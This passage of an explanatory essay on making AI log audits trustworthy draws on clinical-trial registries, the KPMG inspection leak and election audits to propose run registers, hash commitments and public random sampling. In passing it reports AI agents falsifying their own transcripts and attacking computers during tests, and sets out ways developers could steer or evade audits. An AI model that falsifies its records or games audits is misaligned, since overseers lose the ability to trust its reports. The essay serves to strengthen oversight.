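GSK provided forms for all 275 patients, so the researchers, not GSK, chose whose to read. They chose the 85 patients listed as having left the trial and eight others known to have become suicidal. Reading those 93 patients' forms took about 1,000 hours, and the researchers did not have time for the rest.

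This was a sensible targeted search, but it can't show how many events the company's report missed among the other 182 patients. Checking a random 20 of them would have taken about 215 more hours and given at least a rough estimate. An AI developer could similarly limit how much an auditor reviews by granting access to every transcript through a slow enough viewer.

The researchers could at least tell that some records were missing, because the company had numbered the pages and the trial had a known list of patients. The forms they checked lacked at least 1,000 pages, and one contained a sheet stating that pages 114 to 223 were absent.

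### The dispute over the reanalysis

GSK told the researchers in 2013 that the original article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views". BioEdge's *Approved anti-depressant deemed unsafe* later quoted the company's reply that the reanalysis did not affect patient safety, because paroxetine had carried a warning about suicide risk in young people for more than a decade.

Nine of the 22 original authors objected in a letter, which Healy (2015) published with a response in *Study 329*. They said they, not the company, had added the extra outcomes, and had done so before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. By then, specialists had come to think the main depression scale worked poorly for young people. The nine also thought it unfair to judge the trial by a newer system for classifying side effects, and criticised the reanalysis for not testing whether the differences in harms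 could be due to chance.

The first objection could be valid, since researchers may have honest reasons to change their minds. But GSK's report mentioned a plan made before the data were unblinded, and Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked the company for it without success. A dated public entry would have settled the matter quickly.

The complaint about chance is fair too, and the answer depends heavily on how cases are counted. The 2001 article reported suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in five patients on paroxetine and one on placebo. If the drug had no effect, a gap like that would arise by chance about one time in five. The reanalysis counted eleven and two, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in fifty. It also listed three cases that others might reasonably classify differently.

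The reanalysts had conflicts of interest too. David Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and lawyers in a class action over the trial had paid Jon Jureidini for his analysis. They disclosed this and put their data tables online for others to check. The original 2001 paper had given readers less information. Healy agreed with the original authors that nobody could claim a definitive analysis.

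The journal has still not retracted the original article. It attached its first warning 24 years after publication, as described in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge has since dismissed the critic's lawsuit against the publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

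### Who decides now

Cases like these led to several new institutions, which hand different decisions to different people.

| Institution | What outsiders get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registries | The plan and the intended number of patients, then summary results | The sponsor writes the entry, but before it knows the results |
| European Medicines Agency, Policy 0070 | Clinical study reports for medicines it has assessed | The agency, after the company proposes redactions |
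| YODA Project | Data on individual patients | A team at Yale University |
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com | Data on individual patients | An independent panel, after the sponsor checks the request |
| Vivli | Data on individual patients | An independent panel or the sponsor, depending on the trial |

Leading medical journals began enforcing registration in 2005 by refusing to publish new trials unless the sponsor had registered them before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law then required sponsors to post summary results for many trials, whether or not they were published. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials the law covered, and had posted them at all for 64%. Anyone could measure this shortfall because the registry also listed the trials that had no results.

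The European agency adopted Policy 0070 in 2014. Under it, the agency publishes reports without waiting for requests, so nobody has to guess what to ask for. But it suspended most publication in 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed only in 2023. The policy also left data on individual patients for a later stage.

The three request systems fill that gap. A researcher submits a proposal with an analysis plan, signs an agreement if the proposal is approved, and usually works in a secure research environment. Of the three, YODA gives the company the least control over approval. Johnson & Johnson, its largest contributor, agreed in 2014 to let the Yale team decide who could use its trial data.

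A panel judges the research question and the researchers' competence, but it doesn't choose which patients' data they see. Approved researchers normally get the data for the whole trial, apart from details removed for privacy. AI developers could most easily copy this full access. The requirement for a plan discourages outsiders from hunting for a damaging result, but it is harder to apply to AI logs because an investigator often doesn't know in advance what to look for. METR found out how many agents had falsified their transcripts only by following up on something unexpected.

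Researchers have also made little use of access to trial data. Ann Marie Navar and colleagues reported in 2016 that researchers had requested only about 15% of the 3,255 trials then available on three platforms. A review that Retraction Watch cited in 2015 found just 37 published reanalyses of trials, five of them by people unconnected with the original work. A third of the 37 reached a different interpretation from the original. Opening records doesn't ensure that anyone checks them, and a developer that opened its logs might find that few people had the time or money to read them.

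### Whether it worked

In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA data, so the inflation had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. In relative terms it fell less, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs had smaller effects.

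Public registration probably helped get trials published. The researchers found registry numbers for 22 of the 30 trials, and journals published all 22, although the articles misreported two of them. At least five of the eight trials without numbers went unpublished, and those five were all negative trials of the antidepressant vilazodone. This doesn't prove that registration helped, since the unregistered trials may have been older.

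Registration doesn't stop a sponsor from describing a trial favourably. In November 2026, Kennedy argued in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that a leading psychiatry journal had published a depression trial as positive although the FDA had judged it negative. Kennedy spent more than 200 hours reading FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings to make the case.

### A register of evaluation runs

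Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the FDA had a list of all 74, and Le Noury and colleagues could tell which forms they hadn't read because the trial had a fixed list of 275 patients. A registered plan and a fixed list of participants give reviewers a sampling frame before anyone knows the results.

AI logs usually have neither. Engineers stop tests, change the instructions and start again, and nobody outside the company knows how many attempts there were. Anthropic had to work out after the fact which of its runs might have had internet access, and it missed a batch. A register of evaluation runs could supply the missing list, with an entry for each batch containing roughly the following.

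| Entry | When the developer records it | Problem it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Batch number, model version, test version, planned number of runs | Before the batch starts | Whole batches that an auditor never receives |
| Tools and internet access, as measured on the machines | At the start | Test environments that are online by mistake |
| How runs will be scored, and which ones may be excluded | Before the batch starts | Measures changed after the results came in |
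| Numbers of runs started, finished, crashed and excluded | At the end | Failures removed during routine data cleaning |
| What the logs contain, where they are and when they will be deleted | At the end | Records that are about to disappear |

Changes should leave the old entry visible, with a date. Study 329 could then have added outcomes openly, and readers could have judged the reasons for adding them.

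Suppose a developer registers 20 batches of 500 runs and gives an auditor 17 of the batches, all clean. The auditor can see that three batches are missing and ask for them by number. Without the register, the auditor would see 8,500 clean runs and no sign that any were missing.

Some entries in the register would reveal unreleased models, so an outside body could hold those entries privately and publish them later. Customers' ordinary use doesn't come in planned batches, but a developer could register daily totals for each product and model. An auditor could then tell, for instance, if a sample of consumer chats left out most of a model's traffic.

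A harder problem is that AI tests are quick and inexpensive. A drug trial takes years and costs millions, so a sponsor rarely knows the result when it registers. An AI developer could privately run 20 tests in an afternoon, then register only the ten its model passed. Regulators and evaluators could disregard unregistered results, as the journals did with trials, but this wouldn't help because the developer would never cite the other ten. It also wouldn't help with incidents, because no company would seek credit for a run in which its agents attacked someone.

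Registration would therefore have to be automatic. The software that starts a run would create the entry, whether the run was a formal test or an engineer's quick experiment, so nobody would decide which runs to register. Researchers wouldn't have to predict a result or justify the experiment, because the entry would only record that it took place. They might still reasonably dislike having every abandoned idea on record.

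## How can an auditor check that a sample is complete and fairly drawn?

A register of runs would give auditors a list to draw from, but the developer would still control the software that fills it in. Financial auditors and election officials also work from lists that someone else compiled, and they have ways to test the list and stop anyone from steering the draw. For AI logs, their methods suggest seven steps:

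1. Define the population.
2. Have the developer commit to a list of every record in it.
3. Test the list against records from another source.
4. Draw the sample with randomness that neither side controls.
5. Collect the chosen records quickly.
6. Count every missing or refused record as a possible failure.
7. Search for particular problems as well, and report the results separately.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a developer's agents attacked real computers during tests in September.

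### Defining the population

ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, defines the population as the data that the auditor samples and wants to draw conclusions about. This definition treats the population and the sampling frame as the same thing, which is safe only if nothing is missing from the frame. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition, therefore tells auditors to gather evidence that the population is complete.

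In the example, the auditor could ask for every run that started on the developer's test machines in September, including runs that crashed or that someone stopped. This is safer than asking for every test in which an agent had internet access. Anthropic used roughly that narrower definition in July 2026 and missed a batch. The developer in the example lists 99,400 runs that fit the safer definition and numbers each one.

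### Fixing the list

The developer now has to commit to the list, so that it can't change a record once it knows which ones the auditor wants. It can do this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. For SHA-256, a widely used hash function, nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a developer publishes a transcript's hash in October and hands over an altered version in November, the auditor will notice that the hashes don't match.

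The hash doesn't reveal the transcript. An outsider could confirm a guess about a very short record by hashing the guess, but the developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each record before hashing it.

A Merkle tree lets a single hash stand for a whole list. With eight transcripts, the developer hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. The developer repeats this twice to get one hash, called the root, and publishes it with the number of transcripts. If the auditor later asks for transcript 3, the developer sends it with three other hashes: one for transcript 4, one for the pair 1 and 2, and one for the group 5 to 8. The auditor hashes transcript 3, combines the result with the other hashes in the same way, and checks that the final hash matches the root. With 100,000 transcripts, this takes 17 extra hashes.

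A matching root proves that the transcript has not changed since the developer published the root, but not that the transcript was accurate or that the developer logged every run. Hashing the transcripts that agents falsified during the Hugging Face attack would only have preserved the false entries. A developer could also edit transcripts before publishing the root, so publishing a root every day is better than publishing one at the end of the month.

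Colorado uses hashes in this way after elections. Each county keeps a ballot manifest, which lists the size and storage location of each batch of paper ballots. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), most counties must hash this manifest and the file of machine-read votes, then upload both by the tenth day after the election. The state doesn't choose which ballots to check until the thirteenth day.

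### Testing the list against other records

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Its *AS 2315* warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They have to sample from a source that would include the omitted items. For example, an auditor can look for unrecorded debts by sampling the payments a company made later, and for unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents. METR's message tracing at OpenAI worked in much the same way.

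An AI auditor could check the developer's list against records of billing, computing use or network traffic. In the example, the cloud company that rents out the test machines reports that the machines started 100,000 runs in September, 600 more than the developer listed. The developer finds 400 of these in a folder that its export had skipped and adds them to the list under a new, dated root, but nobody can explain the other 200.

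Few real comparisons would be this neat. If the auditor can reconcile computing use only to within 1%, about 1,000 average runs out of 100,000 could be missing without anyone noticing. Comparing totals is therefore a good way to find missing batches, but not a few missing runs. The auditor could also draw 300 entries at random from the network records and look for the matching transcripts. If all 300 turn up, the list is probably missing less than 1% of the activity in those records, by the rule of three.

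The comparison is worth little if both sets of records come from the same database. Colorado requires the ballot manifest to be independent of the voting system, and counties must check that the number of machine-read votes equals the number of ballot cards in the manifest.

No method of sampling can make up for unreliable records. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, call an audit "mere theater" if there isn't strong evidence that the records are accurate enough. Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, examined the 2020 presidential election in Georgia, where officials counted the ballots twice by machine and once by hand. Stark found no indication of widespread fraud, but the three counts disagreed substantially, even about how many ballots voters had cast.

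### Rolling dice in public

In November 2026, Texas began its first mandatory statewide risk-limiting audit, in which officials check a random sample of paper ballots. If the reported winner actually lost, the audit has a guaranteed minimum chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects the result. Radcliffe's *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026) reports that 16 states already use such audits. KWBU's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit* (2026) shows officials rolling dice to determine which ballots to check.

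Under Colorado's rules for selecting ballots from across the state, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to create a number of at least 20 digits, called the seed. The state enters the seed into a published program, which uses SHA-256 to turn it into a series of ballot numbers. The same seed always gives the same ballot numbers, so anyone can check the draw. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a meeting at which 20 dice were used to produce a 20-digit seed.

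The developer must fix its numbered list of runs before anyone chooses the random seed that determines the sample. If it knew the seed first, it could give the bad runs numbers that the draw would miss. If it could choose the seed afterwards, it could keep trying seeds until it got a sample with no bad runs. With 100 bad runs in 100,000 and a sample of 3,000, that would take about 20 tries on average, or a few seconds on a computer. An auditor who had already seen some of the logs could look for a seed that picks the worst runs.

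The two sides can create the seed without meeting. Each chooses a long secret number and sends the other its hash. Once both hashes have arrived, they reveal the numbers and add them to get the seed. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's. The side that reveals last could still refuse if it dislikes the result, so the two sides should agree beforehand that a refusal counts as a failed audit.

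### What KPMG did with advance notice

Even a fairly drawn sample is of limited use if the developer learns which records were chosen while it can still edit them. The PCAOB had this problem with KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms. The PCAOB uses confidential criteria to choose which of each firm's audits to inspect, and reveals its choices only when it is ready to begin.

*In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how KPMG got the list early. The PCAOB's 2013 inspections had found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, and the firm badly wanted better results. In 2015, it hired a PCAOB employee who brought along that year's confidential list. KPMG used the list to prepare staff for inspectors' questions but doesn't appear to have changed any files. It had already locked the files for all but two of the audits.

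In March 2016, another PCAOB employee, angry at missing a promotion, read the names of 13 KPMG clients over the phone to a former colleague who had moved to the firm. KPMG had issued its audit reports, but this time the files were still open because professional standards allowed 45 days to finish assembling the paperwork. Senior staff used the time to review the files for seven banks and suggest revisions.

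Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG audited banks' general allowances for loan losses, but in 2016 they had no comments on the subject and singled out two of the reviewed audits as unusually good. After KPMG discovered and reported the leak in 2017, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in KPMG's work on loan-loss allowances in six of them. The comparison is rough because these were different banks, but advance notice had clearly made the original selection a poor guide to KPMG's work.

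KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over its illicit use of PCAOB data and cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that a judge threw out the executive's convictions and those of three people who had pleaded guilty. The government's case depended on the PCAOB's confidential information being "property", and the government had conceded that it could not show this, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.

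If auditors roll dice to choose the sample after the developer has locked its records, there is no list to leak beforehand. Auditors who choose by risk, as the PCAOB does, have to keep their list secret. In either case, the developer should lock the records early. KPMG now locks its files within two business days of issuing a report.

Auditors should also collect the chosen records quickly, because a delay gives the developer time to lose a transcript or prepare a convenient explanation for it. Hashes would expose any edits made in that time, but they wouldn't prevent either of these. Colorado publishes the list of selected ballots by midnight on the day of the dice rolls. Two people from different parties then retrieve the ballots, or watch county staff do so, and check the seals on the containers.

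### Counting what doesn't arrive

Some of the chosen records may be missing, or the developer may refuse to hand them over. Under ISA 530, if auditors can't test a selected item in any suitable way, for example because documents have been lost, they must treat it as a failure. They may replace an item only when the test doesn't apply to it, as with a properly cancelled cheque. By this standard, OpenAI could not simply have replaced the chats it lost from the copyright sample.

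The PCAOB's rule is a little more flexible. Auditors can leave missing items unexamined if their conclusion would stay the same even with all of those items counted as wrong. Otherwise, they should consider looking for other evidence. Either way, they must consider whether the reasons for the gaps cast doubt on the honesty of the company's managers or staff.

Bañuelos and Stark extended this approach to ballots missing from the manifest. Suppose the manifest puts 142 ballots in a box and the draw picks the 142nd, but the box holds only 140. The auditors treat the missing ballot as if it had a vote for every losing candidate. If the manifest lists 22,371 ballots but there could have been up to 24,000, they draw from the numbers 1 to 24,000 and treat any number above 22,371 the same way.

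Bañuelos and Stark proved that this keeps the risk of confirming the wrong winner within the limit the auditors set. Auditors don't need to allow for missing ballots that the draw doesn't pick. They need only an upper limit on the total number of ballots, for instance from the signatures voters leave at polling places. *MERGE* (2024), a proposal for people who vote far from home, applies the same rule to ballots delayed or lost in the post.

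In the AI example, the list has 99,800 runs but the cloud company counted 100,000. The auditor therefore draws 3,000 numbers between 1 and 100,000, and six of them belong to the 200 unexplained runs. The developer refuses to hand over four other sampled runs, citing a partner's confidential software. The auditor reads the remaining 2,990 and finds two attacks.

| What the auditor counts as a failure | Failures | Rate in the sample | Highest rate left open (95% confidence) |
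|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the runs the auditor read | 2 of 2,990 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| Attacks, refused runs and missing runs | 12 of 3,000 | 0.40% | 0.65% |
| The same, after an independent reader clears the four refused runs | 8 of 3,000 | 0.27% | 0.48% |

The 0.21% figure is valid only if the ten unseen runs are like the others, so the auditor should report it alongside the 0.65% figure. The gap between them gives the developer a good reason to find the missing runs and let an independent reader see the refused ones.

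Missing records affect the result of a log audit much more than that of most elections. The winner of the Texas Senate race led by 12 percentage points, so a few lost ballots could hardly change the outcome. In the example, the auditor found only two attacks, so the ten unseen runs could change the result substantially. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error, but about 0.2% of the chosen numbers would still have no matching run.

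The two sides should also agree in advance on what happens if the sample contains too many failures. Colorado draws more ballots until the evidence is strong enough or officials have counted everything by hand. An AI auditor usually can't read everything, but the agreement could require a second, larger draw.

### Adding targeted searches

A random sample of 3,000 could easily miss the worst attack of the month, so the auditor should also search for attacks. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors likewise examine individually any items too important to leave to chance, and exclude them from the group they sample.

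Suppose the auditor searches all 99,800 listed runs, reads the 500 most suspicious and finds 40 attacks that were not in the sample. The auditor can then report at least 42 attacks, but can't use the 40 to estimate the rate, because those runs were chosen for being suspicious. If the auditor added the 500 runs to the sample, the rate would appear to be 42 in 3,490, or 1.2%, about 18 times the rate in the random sample.

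The auditor can also use the sample to check the search. Finding two attacks in 2,990 runs gives an estimate of about 67 in the whole list, so the search may well have missed some, though the true number could be anywhere from 42 to about 200. The auditor can also check whether the search would have flagged the two attacks in the sample, as a very small elusion test.

An auditor's searches can tip off the company. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about scam adverts on Meta's platforms. Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the adverts it found. This made its platforms look cleaner to the regulators than they were. If Meta had first committed to a list of all its adverts, the regulators could have seen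 which ones had disappeared.

### Research on companies that adapt to an audit

Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied audits in which the auditor sends test cases to a model instead of reading its logs. For example, the auditor might send loan applications and compare how often the model approves men and women. The company could give the auditor different answers from those its customers get, or change the model after the audit.

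In 2022, Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang defined an audit as manipulation-proof if the auditor asks enough questions that any model giving the same answers would have nearly the same gap between the groups. This assumes that the auditor knows what family of models the developer's belongs to. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) calculates how biased a model could be while still matching every answer the auditor received. Logs avoid the problem of a developer later switching to such a model, because the switch can't alter records the developer has already committed to.

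An auditor may also be able to recognise implausible answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée et al., 2025) defines an auditor's prior as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect for the task. If a lender's answers fit no model in that set, the lender has probably altered them. The method requires the prior to be close to the truth, and Godinot and colleagues add that the company must not know the exact prior. An auditor who has tested an agent independently has a similar advantage when reading its logs.

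Without such knowledge, cheating is easy. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, split equally between two groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing just two answers. The auditor can include some cases whose true answers are already known. If the company changes m of n answers, the chance that at least one of k known cases exposes it is:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

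Here q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a known case. If the company changes two of 400 answers, the auditor has five known cases and q is 0.8, the auditor catches the company only 2% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's sample from the company. The company first answers a much larger set of cases and commits to its answers. The auditor then picks a random subset and collects those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an item from a database without revealing which one. A company that wants to skew the audit therefore has to change answers across the whole set.

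In calculations on three datasets, this method often roughly doubled the auditor's chance of catching the company. The improvement depends on the company wanting to be fairly sure of passing (80% in these calculations), because it then has to overcorrect in case the random subset looks worse than the whole set. A company that would accept an even chance of failing could change about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and known cases would be no more likely to expose it. The method also did badly when one group was small. On a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, the auditor was still very unlikely to catch the company, even with 50 known cases.

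Fetching an answer took about 0.03 seconds from a database of 128 megabytes and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gigabytes. That is a short wait for yes-or-no answers, but a large collection of agent transcripts would take up far more space.

A biased ready-made sample can pass simple statistical tests of whether it is representative. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) advises auditors not to let the company choose the sample freely, and to keep access to the full dataset where possible. It also recommends larger samples, which leave much less room for undetectable manipulation.

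### Proofs that keep the logs hidden

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could prove that the auditor's classifier flagged 12 of the transcripts behind a published root without showing the auditor any of them. Researchers have designed such proofs for checking fairness, including one for decision trees, a simple type of model. Godinot and colleagues note that these proofs usually need the company's active cooperation and can take a lot of extra computing. The amount of computing would be especially large if the classifier were a large language model.

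An attested audit instead relies on secure hardware, like the enclave AVERI used to test a Google model. It usually takes much less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

Either method can show that someone ran the right program on the committed records, but not that the list was complete. In the example, the proof would still be valid if 200 runs were missing. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could rule out serious deception by a company only at the highest of their four assurance levels, which was not yet feasible in January 2026. Hashed lists and public dice rolls are much simpler, and Colorado's counties already use them.
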